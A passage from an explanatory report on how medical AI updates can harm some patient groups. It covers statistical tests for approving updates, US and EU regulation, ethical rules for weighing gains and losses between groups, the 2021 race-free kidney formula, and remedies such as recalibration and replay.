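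The maker can also set wider margins for small groups. With 100 patients and 16% of answers flipping, the margin must be about 11 points for a harmless update to have an 80% chance of passing. That margin is larger than the 8-point loss that caused concern. Wider margins would give the weakest protection to the patients the maker knows least about.

### Choosing the comparator

If each update may be 1 point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates can lower accuracy by 10 points without any of them failing. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same thing can happen if researchers compare each new drug with the last one that passed. Comparing every update with the original version prevents bio-creep, but if earlier updates have raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, the next one can erase that gain and still pass.

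The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version. This prevents a sudden loss of earlier gains, but not a gradual one. The table shows how far accuracy could fall with a 1-point margin, assuming the tests measure accuracy perfectly.

| Comparator | Lowest accuracy after ten updates from the original 85% | Lowest accuracy after ten updates from an improved 90% |
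|---|---|---|
| Last version | 75% | 80% |
| Original version | 84% | 84%, possibly in one update |
| Both | 84% | 84%, after at least six updates |
| Every earlier version | 84% | 89% |

Comparing an update with every earlier version protects patients most, because the update is then held to the level of the best one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest limiting the total loss across a series of updates. Either way, the maker should compare versions separately for each group, since average accuracy can hold steady while group B loses a little at every update.

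Feng and colleagues simulated such policies for a model with a yes-or-no answer, using a 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each of the developer's proposals lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Each proposal looked like an acceptable trade, but every two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, the developer kept retraining on a growing set of data, so the proposals generally got better.

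| Policy | Final sensitivity, slowly worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals | Average sensitivity over time, improving proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every earlier version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Release everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
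| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last version caused bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by about 7 points. In the second, comparing only with the original version allowed earlier gains to be lost. The policy that compared each update with every earlier version avoided both problems. It also kept an error budget, which limits the number of bad approvals expected over a period. Each new test uses part of the budget, and the developer can use that part again once the test is far enough in the past.

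The last column shows the drawback of caution. By the end of that simulation, every policy that allowed updates had reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but the policy of releasing every update got there sooner, so patients spent less time with the weaker versions. That policy worked only because this developer's proposals were usually good.

These policies are also designed for patients and data that stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues changed which version was better over time, the policy with the error budget averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that can cope with such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

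Even a well-designed test shows only how the model performs when tested. Chakraborty (2026) complains in *Beyond P-Values* that the FDA's guidance does not specify how makers should quantify safety over time.

### Testing on the same patients again

Good test data are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them for one update after another. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, shows how this can go wrong even if the developer never sees the data. In the paper's simulation, a developer starts with the best possible model, so any change makes it worse, and tries 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The developer learns only whether each change passed, and after a pass changes the model further in the same direction.

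With an ordinary test and a 10% error rate for each change, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of simulations. By the end, the AUROC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated a rise of at least 0.02. The developer had learned the quirks of those 100 cases from the test results alone.

Reporting only a pass or a fail is still worthwhile, because it limits how much the developer can learn. It also lets a statistician count the possible sequences of results. Each result can lead the developer to propose a different next version, so 15 rounds of testing could involve any of 32,767 tests. Dividing the error rate equally among them prevents the problem but makes each test extremely strict.

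Feng and colleagues found methods that waste less of the permitted error. When an update passes, its share goes to later tests. The methods also account for the fact that successive versions are often similar and tend to pass or fail together. In a simulation with 15 rounds of mostly helpful retraining, equal division approved 2 updates on average and reached a final AUROC of 0.75, while the best new method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

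A maker can cause the same problem in a single round by testing many candidate versions and releasing any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. So a maker that requires every group to pass has to correct for the number of versions it tries, but not for the number of groups.

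### Screening out lucky improvements

Makers often choose the update that scored best among many candidates. If they then cite that score as evidence of improvement, part of the apparent gain is luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a false improvement if it looks better on the data used to choose it but is no better on fresh cases. Across 12 retrospective clinical tasks, 20.0% of the updates accepted under a rule that allowed any gain were false improvements, compared with none of those accepted under Sunaryono's BRIDGE procedure.

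BRIDGE divides the available cases into three parts. It selects the best candidate using two parts and scores it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance. It accepts the update only if the gain exceeds a small margin in about 95% of the resamples.

For the clinical tasks, the score was net benefit, which counts correct warnings and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If doctors act when a patient's predicted risk reaches 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correct warning. The margin was equivalent to five extra correct warnings per 1,000 patients, after subtracting the penalty.

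The result is encouraging but less broad than "12 clinical tasks" suggests. Eight of the tasks came from two US health surveys, and the reduction was not statistically clear when Sunaryono used the six data sources, rather than the 12 tasks, as the units of analysis. The updates were mostly new decision thresholds and blends of different models, not models retrained on data from newer patients.

BRIDGE also judges only the overall score. In the 1,000-patient example, the lower limit corresponding to its rule is an accuracy gain of about 1.4 points, well above its margin of 0.5, so the update would pass and group B would get a version that is worse for them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports a similar problem with averages, where changes to a model seemed to have little effect elsewhere but completely rewrote its answers for one category of cases. A maker could use BRIDGE to reject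 improvements that are due to chance, but would still need a separate test for each group.

### Checking only the cases where the versions disagree

For a model that answers yes or no, non-inferiority tests are also cheaper if the maker establishes the right answer only where the two versions disagree, as in the previous section. If the test needs 500 patients from group B and the update changes the answer for 16% of them, the maker has to establish the right answer for only about 80 patients.

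The maker can sometimes put a limit on the loss of accuracy without knowing the right answers. If two versions disagree on 2% of group B's scans, the group's accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 2 points, whichever version is right. If the versions agree on every scan in a random sample of as few as 60 from the group, the maker can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 5% of the group's scans, and therefore that any loss is under 5 points.

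*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure called DISCERN. The tester first runs both versions on new cases and measures how often they disagree. If that rate is not low enough to prove the update safe, the tester finds the right answers for a random sample of the disagreements. The statistical limits remain valid however often the tester checks the results, so the test can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Stopping an ordinary test early would raise its error rate.

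With a 1-point margin, 56% of the tests of acceptable updates could be completed without knowing the right answer to any case. When the old and new versions disagreed more often, DISCERN needed the right answers to a median of 327 cases, compared with 2,906 when the tester chose cases without regard to disagreement. DISCERN also detected 98.6% of the updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points.

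None of the tests involved medical data, and most of the harmless updates changed hardly any answers. Retraining a medical model may change many more. In the running example, the versions disagree on 9% of all patients and 16% of group B, so the maker would need the correct answers for both sets of patients.

DISCERN can also give a separate verdict for each group. Each verdict is a separate claim, so DISCERN divides the permitted error among the groups. Zhang and colleagues instead make a single decision about the whole update. In 72 tests with eight groups each, DISCERN found 89% of the losses that Balachandran had deliberately introduced.

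For a series of updates, DISCERN uses a smaller error rate each time to keep the chance of ever giving a false verdict low. This does not rule out bio-creep, the gradual loss of performance over successive updates, although Balachandran argues that it does. If each update is up to 1 point worse than the last, ten updates can all pass correctly and still lose nearly 10 points in total. To prevent this, the maker would also have to compare each update with the original and with the best earlier version.

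The guarantee also requires that the choice of which cases to check not depend on the right answer, a condition hospitals could easily break. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they suspect have cancer. If the maker used only cases that already had a biopsy result, the test would leave out cancers nobody had suspected, which could include those the new version had stopped finding.

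## Deciding when a loss for some patients is acceptable

A maker can prove that group B loses no more than 5 points from an update without showing why a 5-point loss is tolerable and an 8-point loss is not. Someone has to decide how far gains for some patients can justify losses for others. Medical device laws require makers and regulators to weigh benefits against risks, but mostly leave open how to do this when the benefits and risks fall on different people.

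### What device law says about a known loss

For new kinds of device and the riskiest ones, reviewers follow the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019). The factors include how large, likely and lasting the benefits are and, for diagnostic devices, the harm from false alarms and missed disease. If benefits differ between groups and the maker can identify the groups that benefit, the FDA may authorise the device only for them. But the guidance does not rank the factors or limit how much one group may lose for another's gain. It also does not apply to the 510(k) route that most AI devices take, as the National Law Review points out. The FDA has separate benefit-risk guidance for that route.

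The FDA says changes suitable for a PCCP are those "intended to maintain or improve the safety or effectiveness of the device". A maker could argue that the update in the 1,000-patient example qualifies because it makes the device more accurate overall. A reviewer could reply that the same guidance calls for the device to stay safe and effective "across the intended use populations", which include group B. The maker's impact assessment must discuss the risk of bias, but the guidance does not specify how much bias would rule out an update.

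European law is no more precise. Under Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against "the benefits to the patient". In the example, some patients benefit and others lose, and the regulation has no rule for offsetting one group's losses against the other's gains. Makers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

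From August 2028, the AI Act will also require makers of medical devices that use AI to use sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could affect health, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for specific groups. A maker could meet that last duty by reporting that the new version is right for 77% of group B. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a group and no maximum gap between groups.

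### A device the FDA restricted to one group

Boston Scientific asked the FDA to approve an implanted defibrillator, which also coordinates the heart's contractions, for patients with mild heart failure. In a trial of about 1,800 people, the device reduced the combined risk of death and worsening heart failure by about a third. The benefit was concentrated in the 70% of patients with left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, whose risk fell by about half. The other patients had no clear benefit and possibly some harm, so in 2010 the FDA approved the wider use only for patients with the block.

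In the 1,000-patient example, the equivalent would be to authorise the new version for group A and keep the old one for group B. There appears to be no public case in which the FDA restricted or refused an update to medical AI for such a reason. That is only weak evidence that it never happens, because the FDA publishes the devices it clears but generally not the applications it turns down.

Outsiders also have little information to help them spot such a case, since most AI devices come without results for separate patient groups. Price (2026) adds in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the usual system for reporting problems does not cover worse performance for a particular group, so the FDA may never learn of a loss that appears after release.

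### When a loss might be unlawful discrimination

American hospitals have a separate duty under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Health programmes that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this to tools that support decisions about patients' care, including AI. The rule is section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). It bans discrimination through the use of such tools and requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to do two further things:

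- identify the tools that use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input
- reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The rule does not define "reasonable efforts" or specify how much worse a tool may perform for one group. It would probably not help group B if its members have only an older scanner in common, because scanner type is not a protected characteristic. That could change if hospitals with older scanners mainly served patients of one race.

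A model that reads only images can also escape close attention. It does not take race or sex as an input, so the duties to identify tools and reduce their risks do not cover it, though the general ban still does. These duties also fall on hospitals and insurers that use the tools. HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that a different rule applies to developers of health software, although a hospital that builds its own model may have to follow both.

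Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule insofar as they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but Section 92.210 was not among them. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions still apply.

How strictly HHS will enforce it is less certain. Before hospitals had to comply in May 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that policy priorities were changing and that several online compliance resources had disappeared. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A neutral policy no longer violates those regulations merely because it has unequal effects. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but as evidence of intentional discrimination.

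LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says the change applies only to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that an unintended loss for Black patients no longer counts as discrimination under section 92.210 either. Most losses from retraining are unintended. The July rule does not directly change how the law treats discrimination by sex, age or disability.

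### Weighing missed disease against false alarms

Before comparing groups, a maker has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The update in the 1,000-patient example corrects 60 answers and spoils 30. Suppose that all 60 corrections are false alarms removed and all 30 new errors are missed cancers. Accuracy still rises from 85% to 88%. If one missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, however, the total harm also rises:

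Change in harm = 30 × 10 − 60 × 1 = 240 units

One unit of harm equals the harm of one false alarm. The break-even weight for a missed cancer is 60 ÷ 30 = 2, so the update does more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

The same weights can favour an update that lowers accuracy. The later Siemens prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested missed 11 fewer bleeds in the skull but raised 22 more false alarms. If a missed bleed counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the update reduced harm by 11 × 10 − 22 = 88 units.

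A hospital's threshold for acting can suggest a weight. Suppose that doctors treat patients whose risk is at least t, and that at exactly t they think treating and not treating are equally good. The expected benefit of treating a sick patient must then equal the expected harm of treating a healthy one:

t × harm of a miss = (1 − t) × harm of a false alarm

Weight of a miss = (1 − t) ÷ t

A threshold of 10% implies a weight of 9, which makes the update worse by 210 units. A threshold of 5% implies a weight of 19, which makes it worse by 510 units. Inferring the weight from the threshold works only if the hospital chose its threshold with these harms in mind. If it chose the threshold to limit the number of alerts, the weight reflects its staffing more than its view of missed cancers.

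Patients may choose very different weights from doctors, and from one another. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues asked American women how many false-positive mammograms they would accept to save one life. They found that 63% would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. These figures are not weights for a missed cancer, since finding a cancer does not always save a life, but they suggest that many women would reject an update that removed 60 false alarms but added 30 missed cancers.

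The weighted total also leaves out who bears the harm. It is 240 units whether the 30 missed cancers are spread across all patients or all in group B.

### Four rules for the same update

Suppose again that all errors are equally bad. In group A, the update corrects 56 wrong answers and makes 18 right answers wrong. In group B, it corrects 4 and makes 12 wrong. A maker or regulator might adopt any of four ethical rules, which give different reasons for releasing or rejecting the update.

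**Choose the highest total benefit.** The update passes under this rule because it adds 30 right answers overall. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for this kind of rule in the 1950s. Suppose a person has to choose a version without knowing which of the 1,000 patients they will be, with an equal chance of being each. They should choose the new version because it gives them an 88% chance of a right answer instead of 85%.

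The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up everyone's benefits does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but group B's patients get nothing from group A's gains. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser has a chance of being in group A, but real patients in group B don't, because they are already being scanned on the older scanner.

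A rule that **no patient may be made worse off** would block the update because of its 30 negative flips, and the 60 patients whose answers it corrects would keep their wrong ones. Applied strictly, the rule would also block almost any other retrained model.

**Make no group worse off.** The update fails this rule too, but only because group B does worse. The 18 negative flips in group A do not matter here, since the group as a whole gains. The result depends on which groups the maker defines, and if it defines enough of them, at least one will probably lose.

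This rule also favours whichever version came first. Suppose the maker had started with the new version and later developed the old one. Switching to the old version would raise group B's accuracy from 77% to 85% but lower group A's from 89.2% to 85%, so the rule would block that change too. A defender could reply that doctors have learned when to trust the existing version, and that causing a new error is worse than failing to correct an old one. These arguments justify caution about any change, but they don't seem strong enough to justify leaving group B at 77% permanently.

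**Giving priority to the worst off**, in its strict form, means comparing only how well each version serves its worst-served group. The old version does better, 85% to 77%, regardless of which version came first. A milder form, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Equality or Priority?*, counts everyone's benefits but gives more weight to people who are worse off. Group A gains 38 right answers and group B loses 8, so the update would fail only if each right answer in group B counted more than 4.75 times as much as one in group A.

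Protecting the worst-off group can still leave another group worse off. If group B's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 87% while group A's rose from 85% to 89.2%, the lowest accuracy for either group would have risen from 85% to 87%. The strict priority rule would then allow the update, but the rule against making any group worse off would still block it.

The worst-off patients may be the sickest, rather than those who get the least accurate answers. A patient with an undetected cancer is generally worse off than a healthy patient with a false alarm. This is another reason to weigh missed disease heavily, within group A as well as group B.

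### Scattered losses and predictable ones

If all we know about a patient is that they are in group A, the update raises their chance of a right answer from 85% to 89.2%. Eighteen of these patients will lose a right answer, but each would have had good reason to accept the update beforehand. A patient in group B would have had good reason to refuse it, because their chance of a right answer falls from 85% to 77%.

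In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends judging risky policies by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, a vaccine that very rarely injures someone can be justifiable because it improves everyone's prospects at the time they receive it. The same reasoning supports accepting the scattered negative flips in group A and treating the loss in group B as a different moral problem, even if both groups had the same number of flips.

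These chances partly reflect ignorance. Once the maker has trained both versions, each version's answer to a particular scan is usually fixed. If somebody discovers that most of the 18 patients in group A have pacemakers, those patients become an identifiable group whose chances fell, even though the model hasn't changed. A maker that never looked for such a pattern would therefore find its update easier to justify than one that looked and found it.

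The argument from prior chances is therefore convincing only if the maker has searched seriously for patients who are likely to be worse off, for instance with the clustering method that Bissoto and colleagues used. How much searching is enough is again a judgement, but the risk of a missed cancer warrants a more thorough search than the risk of a needless second scan.

The argument is also weaker for patients who use a model repeatedly. Someone with diabetes may receive answers from many versions, and could accept an occasional loss if later updates are likely to make up for it. Later updates won't make up for it if each one gives the same person worse answers.

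### Differences over time and between hospitals

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) distinguish two ways an adaptive model can treat similar patients differently. The model can change over time (diachronic variation), or versions in use at the same time can differ (synchronic variation). Hatherley and Sparrow think earlier writers paid too little attention to synchronic variation, which arises when each hospital's copy learns from its own patients.

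Changes over time and differences between hospitals can both affect the quality of care, patients' consent and fairness. If a model changes every few months, what a doctor has learned about its mistakes may be out of date. If it differs between hospitals, two people with identical scans can get different answers on the same day because they live in different places. To tell a patient how accurate the model is, a doctor then has to find out which version the hospital is running.

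Yet local versions can also prevent a loss. In the 1,000-patient example, if only group A's hospitals install the new version, group A gets 803 right answers and group B keeps its 85. The total of 888 is higher than if all hospitals used the same version, and neither group is worse off than before. However, hospitals whose models were equally accurate before the update would now differ in accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

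Under three of the four rules, this split is better than giving everyone the new version, and most people in group B would prefer it too. Withholding the update from group A would restore equality between hospitals but help nobody in group B. A stronger objection to the split than the inequality itself is that the gap may keep growing. If well-equipped hospitals get one improvement after another, makers may have little reason to develop a better model for older scanners.

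### Whether the patients are research subjects

Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) raise an earlier question in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* They argue that there is a strong initial case for classifying the use of a model as research when it keeps learning during patient care. The model gathers information from today's patients to perform better for later ones, and its changes can put today's patients at risk. Doctors who did this with an experimental treatment would normally need ethics committee approval and the patients' consent. On this view, patients whose care involves such a model should have the protections of research subjects.

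US rules for federally funded studies define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that adjusts a model to its own patients could therefore reply that it is only improving its service, as it does when it changes a procedure after reviewing its infection rates. This reply is weaker if a company combines what it learns at many hospitals and sells the result elsewhere.

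Another reply challenges the sharp line between research and care. Faden, Kass and colleagues argue in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013) that hospitals have a duty to learn from the care they give and that patients have some duty to contribute. They would match the protections to the risk and burden of each activity, whether it is called research or care. Price also wants medical AI to support this sort of learning, and argues that hospitals should share information about what works as well as about errors.

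Requiring consent could harm the patients it is meant to protect. Price notes that some groups are less likely to agree to data collection when they have a choice, and that AI typically performs worse on populations unlike those in its training data. If many group B patients refused, the next version might work even worse for that group. Consent still matters, but this risk is a reason to doubt that individual consent alone can make an update fair. US rules already allow ethics committees to waive consent for some research with minimal risk.

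Sparrow and colleagues' argument is strongest for models that change automatically during care. In ordinary retraining, the maker can compare the old and new versions on stored cases and release the new one only if it passes. Using those cases may itself be research, but no patient has to receive an untested version.

### A real revision that moved patients both ways

Doctors have already faced a similar choice with a formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. The formula uses a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 version also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's biology, and that the multiplier could make kidney disease in Black patients look milder than it was.

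Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) published a version without race in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They refitted the formula instead of deleting the race multiplier, so the results changed for everyone. The table applies both published formulas to 60-year-old men. A result below 60 lasting at least three months is a sign of chronic kidney disease.

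| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Patient | 2009 result | 2021 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Black | 69 | 63 |
| 1.3 | Not Black | 59 | 63 |
| 1.4 | Black | 63 | 58 |
| 1.4 | Not Black | 54 | 58 |

At a creatinine level of 1.3, the revision moves the man who is not Black out of the range for kidney disease, and at 1.4 it moves the Black man into that range. In *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations*, Diao and colleagues (2023) projected that, across the US, about 434,000 Black adults would newly count as having chronic kidney disease and about 5.5 million other adults would no longer count as having it.

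Reclassification can help or harm a patient. A lower estimate of kidney function can bring earlier specialist care and a place on the transplant list, but can also lead a doctor to stop a useful drug or reduce its dose. To judge accuracy, Inker and colleagues compared the estimates with direct measurements in about 4,000 people, 14% of whom were Black.

| Estimates within 30% of the measured value | 2009 formula | 2021 formula | Change |
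|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 85.1% | 87.2% | +2.1 points |
| Other patients | 89.5% | 86.5% | −3.0 points |

The typical error also changed direction for Black patients. The old formula overestimated their kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, and the new one underestimates it by 3.6. For other patients, the median overestimate rose from 0.5 to 3.9 units. Part of the risk of overlooking kidney disease therefore moved from Black patients to other patients.

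If an estimate within 30% counts as a right answer, the four rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | 1,000-patient update | 2021 kidney formula |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | Release | Reject |
| No patient worse off | Reject | Reject |
| No group worse off | Reject | Reject |
| Priority to the worst-served group (strict form) | Reject | Adopt |

The kidney formula fails the total-benefit test because accuracy fell for the larger group, lowering the sample average from about 89% to 87%. It passes the priority rule because accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 85.1% to 86.5%. That margin is small, and the sample had only about 580 Black patients.

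A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended in 2021 that all US laboratories adopt the new formula immediately. Its reasons were that the formula left out race, performed acceptably and did not disproportionately affect any one group. In effect, the task force accepted a modest loss for most patients in return for more equal treatment.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises "levelling down", in which developers make a model fairer by making it worse for the people it served best. The criticism partly applies here, because the gap between the two groups narrowed mostly because of the 3-point loss for other patients. But Black patients seem to have gained as well, and the old formula had put them at a disadvantage that could last for years.

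Patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their kidney function falls low enough, so overestimating a Black patient's kidney function could delay their start. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to look for affected patients and correct their waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported. The correction did not add any kidneys, so other patients moved down the list.

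There was also a third option, a formula without race that Inker and colleagues developed using both creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C. It was more accurate than the new formula based on creatinine alone, and the differences between Black patients and others were smaller. But it required an extra test that many laboratories did not routinely offer.

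## Changing the update so that fewer patients lose

A maker can change an update, or how hospitals use it, so that fewer patients get worse answers. Some changes need only a few hundred recent cases and an afternoon's work. Others require the maker to maintain two versions for years, or doctors to read the hardest cases without the AI's help.

### Recalibrating instead of retraining

The cheapest remedy is to keep the old version and correct only its risk estimates. In the simplest form, the maker shifts every patient's risk by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

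log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + a

Here *p* is the old estimate, *q* is the corrected one, and the maker chooses *a* so that the average predicted risk matches the actual rate. If *a* is −0.3, a risk of 12% becomes about 9%. Patients stay in the same order of risk, so the update cannot misrank a pair that the old version ranked correctly.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared this with full refitting. Their score uses 14 survey answers to estimate whether a US high-school student has attempted suicide in the past year. They built it on a 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones. It ranked students well throughout (AUROC 0.85 to 0.86) but overestimated the average risk in three of the four. When they refitted the score on 250 new students, the AUROC fell by about 0.04. About a tenth of students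 reported an attempt, so a sample of 250 includes only about 25 such students to learn from.

Recalibration needs data too. It met the study's calibration target in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data.

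A maker that recalibrates instead of retraining gives up the gains from retraining, which in the 1,000-patient example are 38 extra right answers in group A. Recalibration also cannot help when the signs that separate sick patients from healthy ones have changed, as Guan and colleagues point out. A single correction for everyone can leave predicted risks too high in group A and too low in group B. The maker could correct each group separately, but only with enough recent cases from group B.

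### Moving the threshold

If the maker wants to release the new version, it can still change the score at which an alert goes off. In the tuberculosis program that Codlin and colleagues tested, raising this threshold removed most of the update's extra false alarms. A separate threshold for group B could work equally well if the only problem is that the new version gives lower scores to scans from the older machine.

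If the new version is worse at telling sick from healthy in group B, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. Suppose 8 of the group's 23 wrong answers are missed cancers and 15 are false alarms. A lower threshold might find 5 of the missed cancers but add 20 false alarms. Accuracy in group B would then drop from 77% to 62%. But if a missed cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, total harm would also drop, from the equivalent of 87 false alarms to 62.

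The sample plan in the section on PCCPs fixes the alert threshold, so a maker with that plan would probably need a new application to change the threshold.

### Collecting more cases from the group that loses

If the update is less accurate for group B because the model has seen too few of their scans, adding more might fix the problem. Earlier sections showed that extra data can also lower accuracy for the group it was meant to help, so the maker has to test the result.

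Training on more data does not prevent scattered flips from right to wrong. Yan and colleagues trained the old version of a network on half of a set of everyday photographs and the new version, which had the same design, on the whole set. The error rate fell by about 5 percentage points, but the new version still got 4% of the test images wrong after the old version had got them right.

Adding scans from new group B patients would probably help more than counting the existing scans several times in training. Yan and colleagues tried something similar to repeated counting by giving extra weight to images that the old version got right. Negative flips fell slightly on one dataset, from 6.4% to 5.7%, but rose on another, from 7.8% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the network memorising the heavily weighted images. *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical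 Imaging* (Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which chest X-ray models became fairer, with no significant loss of accuracy, when the researchers kept only one image per patient.

### What happens when a model moves to a new hospital

Many updates adapt a model to a new hospital, which may give patients at the old one worse answers. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this for models that detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland. The researchers trained a model on each hospital's images, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on 5,000 cases from one of the others.

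| Trained at | Fine-tuned at | AUROC at the new hospital | AUROC at the old hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

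The average gain at the new hospital was 0.075, and the average loss at the old one was 0.176. Only the last model gained more than it lost.

Wu and colleagues conclude that one model may not work well everywhere, but the table also suggests that their fine-tuning was unusually destructive. The Boston model scored 0.799 on Stanford's patients before training on any Stanford X-rays, while the Stanford model scored only 0.688 on those same patients after fine-tuning in Boston. In all six cases, the fine-tuned model did worse at its original hospital than a model that had never trained there. Differences between hospitals alone cannot explain this. Training too hard on a small set of new cases probably caused much of the decline.

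### Replaying old data

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old cases into the new training set. Wu and colleagues did not test replay, but they note that the choice of training data affects the result. Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020), in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, tested it with data from two of the same hospitals. They trained a model on NIH X-rays to recognise 14 findings, then adapted it to Boston X-rays with different amounts of the NIH data mixed in.

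| Share of NIH data replayed | Average AUROC at NIH | Hernia at NIH | Average AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.811 | – | 0.783 |
| None | 0.771 | 0.613 | 0.825 |
| 20% | 0.788 | 0.802 | 0.825 |
| 60% | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.825 |
| All | 0.819 | 0.918 | 0.826 |

Replaying 60% of the old data prevented the average loss, and replaying all of it made the model slightly better at NIH than before. Neither reduced its performance in Boston. Without replay, the loss for hernia was worse than the average. The Boston data had no label for hernia, so the new training didn't reward the model for recognising it, and without replay the model was not much better than chance at doing so.

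Replay would therefore probably have prevented much of the loss in the pneumothorax experiment, though it may not have been necessary. In the study by Lenga and colleagues, pneumothorax was one of three findings that did not get worse at NIH even without replay. Wu and colleagues moved a model between the same two hospitals, and its score fell from 0.835 to 0.691. Lenga and colleagues used well over 100,000 Boston images instead of 5,000, trained on all the findings together, and kept the version that did best on separate validation cases. Any of these could explain the different results.

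Replay fails when the maker no longer has the old images, or when it can keep only a few and chooses badly. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) replays the cases whose representation inside the model shifts most during retraining. On COVID-19 CT scans from different hospitals, this reduced forgetting more than replaying random cases did.

There are also substitutes that need no old images:

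- In learning without forgetting, the maker runs the old version on the new hospital's images and trains the new version to reproduce those scores as well as the correct answers. Lenga and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.811 at NIH this way, the same as before the update.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the internal numbers that mattered most for the old cases. It did less well, at 0.794.
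- Freezing most of the model stops those parts from changing at all. In simulations by FDA researchers, reported in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a model with only its last layer free to change remembered old patients well but never fully adapted to new ones, and its performance on current patients slowly declined.

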